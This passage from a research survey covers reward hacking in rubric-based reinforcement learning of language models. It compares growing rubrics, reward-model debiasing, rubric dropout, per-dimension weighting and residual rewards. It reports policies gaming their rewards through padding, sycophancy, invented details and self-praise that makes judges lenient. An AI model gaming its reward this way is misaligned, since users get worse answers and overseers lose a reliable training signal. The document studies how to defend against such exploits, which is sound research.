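2. A language model compares them in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and writes new weighted criteria.
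3. The method merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria per prompt.
4. The judge scores the current responses on the enlarged rubric, and training updates the policy.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday prompts with human-written rubrics and measured how often judges preferred its answers on two public benchmarks. One of them, AlpacaEval, also reports a length-corrected win rate.

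| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written, fixed | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Growing, compared with the starting policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Growing, compared with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

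The growing rubrics beat the fixed human-written one in every column, but correcting for length shrinks their AlpacaEval advantage from about eight points to between two and four. The same correction eliminates the fixed rubric's 16-point gain over the starting model. It may remove some deserved credit, since longer answers can be better, but the uncorrected figures clearly overstate how much the new criteria helped.

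Some of the new criteria covered things that people tend to forget when writing rubrics. One required the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which describes the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues later found in policies trained on fixed rubrics. The method can therefore produce a description of an exploit that no person has noticed yet. But Rezaei and colleagues measured the quality of the final policy and didn't compare how often policies padded their answers when trained with and without the new criteria.

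They also offer a mathematical argument for growing the list. It bounds the distance between the training update that the true reward would give and the one that the rubric gives:

distance ≤ √( average of ‖∇ log π‖² ) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with its correct weight lowers the second factor and so tightens the bound. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which are missing. This takes a disputed point for granted, because sceptics doubt that everything people value can be written as a criterion. Rezaei and colleagues present their method as a step toward a smaller bound and don't claim that it recovers every missing criterion.

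*CARE* (2026) also argues for updating rubrics as hacks emerge, and compares this to collecting new human feedback for a reward model. It distinguishes criteria with loopholes, which need rewriting, from gaps in coverage, which need new criteria.

If updating works because it makes the list more complete, the finished list should work well for training from the start. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested something close to this. Its method rewords and reweights criteria between stages of training but keeps the original requirements, and it gives credit only when the response contains supporting evidence. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, the full method raised the accuracy score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 8.83 to 13.02. Retraining on the finished rubric without further updates reached 9.04, or 5% of the gain. On a benchmark of dental X-rays, retraining this way recovered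 20.7% of the gain.

Ordinary training on Fan and Yoon's initial rubric scored higher than retraining on their final one, with 10.56 against 9.04 on HealthBench and 23.18 against 21.78 on the X-rays. They ran each configuration once, so the difference could be chance. If it holds up, the rubric updates helped mainly because they matched the errors the policy was making at the time, and a new policy that makes different errors gains little from the final rubric.

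### Removing biases from the reward model

With a learned reward model, developers can instead make a list of attributes that the score should ignore. RewardExplainer, the method that He and colleagues built to explain scores, can also supply such a list. They applied it to 50 pairs of responses scored by a reward model based on Mistral-7B, kept the explanations that held up when they edited the responses, and grouped them into six biases:

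- padding
- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back
- covering neighbouring topics that nobody asked about
- assertive phrasing
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence"

They then took ordinary preference pairs, rewrote the worse response to include one of the biases, checked that it was still worse, and fine-tuned the reward model to keep scoring the better one higher. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether known tricks mislead reward models, the Mistral model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on having found the biases. Targeting the biases made a bigger difference on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.1% with ordinary data and to 74.5% with targeted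 data. A newer Skywork model gained only about a point on each benchmark, and its accuracy on sycophantic responses fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. To remove the penalty for hedging, they take many answers with and without a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", record the reward model's internal activations, h, for each, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from every response's activations before computing the score:

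h′ = h − (p · h) p

The correction reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer position, though the reduction in position bias was significant in only three of the five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed. It was 70.1% before the correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% after. The length correction also worked when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

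Removing the direction for agreement didn't fix sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model would otherwise have got right, the five models still favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The removal also reduced their preference for agreeing with users who were right, among other drawbacks. Fein and colleagues consider the preference for particular language models' style unsolved too, because it is hard to separate from content.

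Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, make a similar kind of edit but choose which biases to correct for each new dataset. The final step of the reward models they study is linear, so the score is w · h plus a constant, where w is a list of weights. For each attribute, they train a detector z and compute C, the covariance between h and z. Then they change the weights:

w′ = w − λ · ( w · C / C · C ) · C

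With λ = 1, w′ · C is zero, so the score no longer covaries with the detected attribute on the data used to compute C. This makes sycophancy difficult to correct with any edit of this kind, because if the detector responds to agreement in general, the edit removes the reward for warranted agreement along with the reward for flattery.

BiasReducer selects the edits a dataset requires without labels, but only from edits for attributes that the researchers specified beforehand: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. A preference for invented quotations would stay in the reward unless one of those edits happened to weaken it.

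Unlike most work on correcting reward models, this study went on to train policies. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results:

| Policy | Reward model used | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
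| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original reward made both policies wordier and more sycophantic, and the edits prevented most or all of this. That is good evidence that correcting a named bias in the reward can change what a policy learns. But verbosity and sycophancy were both on the list of named attributes. If the policies had moved to some other exploit, only the quality rating could have shown it, and it rose for one policy and stayed flat for the other. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the policies became less willing to agree with users who were right.

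### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout tries to prevent exploitation without identifying the exploit. At each training step, it removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore earns credit only some of the time. The method scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable.

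Randomly removing criteria affects the noise in training more than the average. If one response beats the others sampled for its prompt on a single criterion of weight 4, and another beats them on four criteria of weight 1, each has an advantage of 4. When every criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both average advantages fall to 2, and the algorithm's rescaling then cancels the change. But the first response's advantage is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Progress toward single-criterion shortcuts should therefore be less steady. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

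In the 8-billion-parameter runs, removing 50% of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science policy's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were removed, so about three-quarters of the decline remained.

The medical result is also fragile. Yang and colleagues trained most configurations once, but repeated 50% dropout on medical prompts with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The first run scored 26.2% and the second 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Block Dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria together, did better than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons. However, the comparison for this policy used the second run of each method, and in the first runs Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

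Dropout can weaken a shortcut that depends on a few criteria, but it can't penalise something that no criterion mentions. If nearly all the criteria reward including more facts, nearly any random half of them will too, so padding still raises the score. Dropout also fails to stop self-praise that makes the judge more lenient on every criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes the related objection that methods of this kind leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes fixing them before training.

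### When the missing attribute was on the list

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a case in which extending the list wouldn't obviously have helped. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts from RubricHub and sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total rubric reward kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. Within that dimension, scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight, fell steadily.

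This is compensation again: conciseness was on the list, but the policy more than made up for the lost points by meeting other criteria.

Their remedy is to give each dimension an equal say, however many criteria it contains. For each dimension, they compare a response with the others sampled for the same prompt:

standing in dimension d = (score in d − group average in d) / (group's standard deviation in d)

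They then average the standings over the dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers. Averaging the raw dimension scores did worse than the ordinary rubric reward on Arena-Hard, at 64.8% against 67.4%. They attribute this to dimensions with a wide spread of scores dominating the average. The table gives average scores over the last third of training.

| Reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA (science) | GPQA Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
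|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric Dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Equal weight per dimension | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Equal weighting helped most in chat and science, where the rubrics were most lopsided. It made answers shorter, but their average length on Arena-Hard still rose by 37% between steps 400 and 600, compared with 38% without equal weighting.

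### Rewarding the residual

Xia and colleagues also tried to cover what the rubric misses without naming it. They took an ordinary reward model's score, subtracted the part that the rubric's dimensions could predict, and added the remainder to the reward. In the split-reward notation, they used an estimate of e as a training signal.

The regression works on standings within each group of responses. Let v be the response's standing on the reward model's score and a₁ to a_k its standings on the rubric dimensions that the prompt covers. The residual is:

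u = ( v − β₁a₁ − … − β_k a_k ) / τ

The β's are the coefficients from a linear regression of v on the a's, and τ is the standard deviation of the prediction error, so u has a standard deviation of 1. The method also removes overlap between the rubric dimensions in the same way, then averages them and u with equal weights.

| Reward | Arena-Hard, late average |
|---|---|
| Rubric only, ordinary sum | 67.4 |
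| Rubric only, equal weight per dimension | 72.5 |
| Reward model only | 77.1 |
| Rubric sum plus reward model | 78.1 |
| Equal weight per dimension, reward model as an extra dimension | 78.1 |
| Equal weight per dimension, residual as an extra dimension | 79.6 |

The single opaque score beat the best rubric-only method by 4.6 points, and adding the rubric improved on it by at most 2.5. On this benchmark, most of what the policy could learn from the rubric was already in a score with no named parts. Arena-Hard may favour the reward model somewhat, because it measures preferences between whole answers, which is what reward models learn to predict. The residual's lead of 1.5 points over the simpler combinations is about half the 3.1-point difference between Yang and colleagues' two identical runs.

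The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the same one that gave higher scores to triple spaces and to invented details on some topics. Xia and colleagues use its residual because it contains qualities the rubric missed. But the residual would also contain a preference for triple spaces, since the rubric doesn't predict that either. The regression can't separate such biases from the missed qualities, and they don't report checking the residual for them.

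The regression even gives those biases more influence. Suppose there is one rubric dimension and its correlation with the reward model's score is 0.6. Then β is 0.6 and τ is 0.8. The table compares adding the reward model's standing directly with adding its residual.

| Response | Rubric standing (a) | Reward model standing (v) | Residual (u) | a + v | a + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better on both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
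| Average on the rubric, liked by the reward model | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Worse on the rubric, liked by the reward model | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The response with the largest residual is the one that scores high on the reward model but low on the rubric. It could be an excellent answer that the rubric scores too low, or an answer with a convincing invented quotation. Because every step is linear, a + u is a weighted sum of the two original standings, 0.25a + 1.25v. In this example, using the residual therefore gives the reward model five times as much weight as the rubric. Some of the improvement on Arena-Hard may come from that shift in weight, and a run that increased the reward model's weight without using a regression would help test this.

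Invented details are a more realistic worry here than triple spaces, which a chat policy rarely writes. The higher win rate suggests that no exploit ruined the answers, but a judge comparing whole answers could easily miss a false detail or a habit that irritates only when repeated.

### Tests on exploits that nobody knew beforehand

To test whether a repair can keep up with a policy, researchers would need to settle on the repair in advance, train a policy against it, and then look for whatever the policy had learned to exploit. Most of these studies used an easier test. The criteria against self-praise and the corrections by Fein and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues targeted exploits that the researchers could already name. RewardExplainer found its own targets, but He and colleagues evaluated the corrected reward models on benchmarks with fixed categories of known tricks, and their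 main experiments didn't train a policy. Rezaei and colleagues trained a policy while discovering new criteria, but they measured its general quality without checking which exploits remained.

Rubric Dropout and equal weighting come closest to closing the gap. Neither requires knowing which shortcut the policy will find, and researchers tested both on benchmarks outside the training data. Xia and colleagues designed equal weighting after seeing conciseness fall in chat, but they also tested it in science and medicine. Both methods reduced the damage late in training, although the decline after the peak continued with dropout and answers kept getting longer with equal weighting. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge also graded answers against rubrics, so it would have missed any exploit that those rubrics didn't cover.

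The planted biases in CHERRL could provide a stricter test. One team would add a hidden preference for some feature to the reward, a second team would apply its repair without knowing the feature, and the first team would count how often the trained policy produced that feature.
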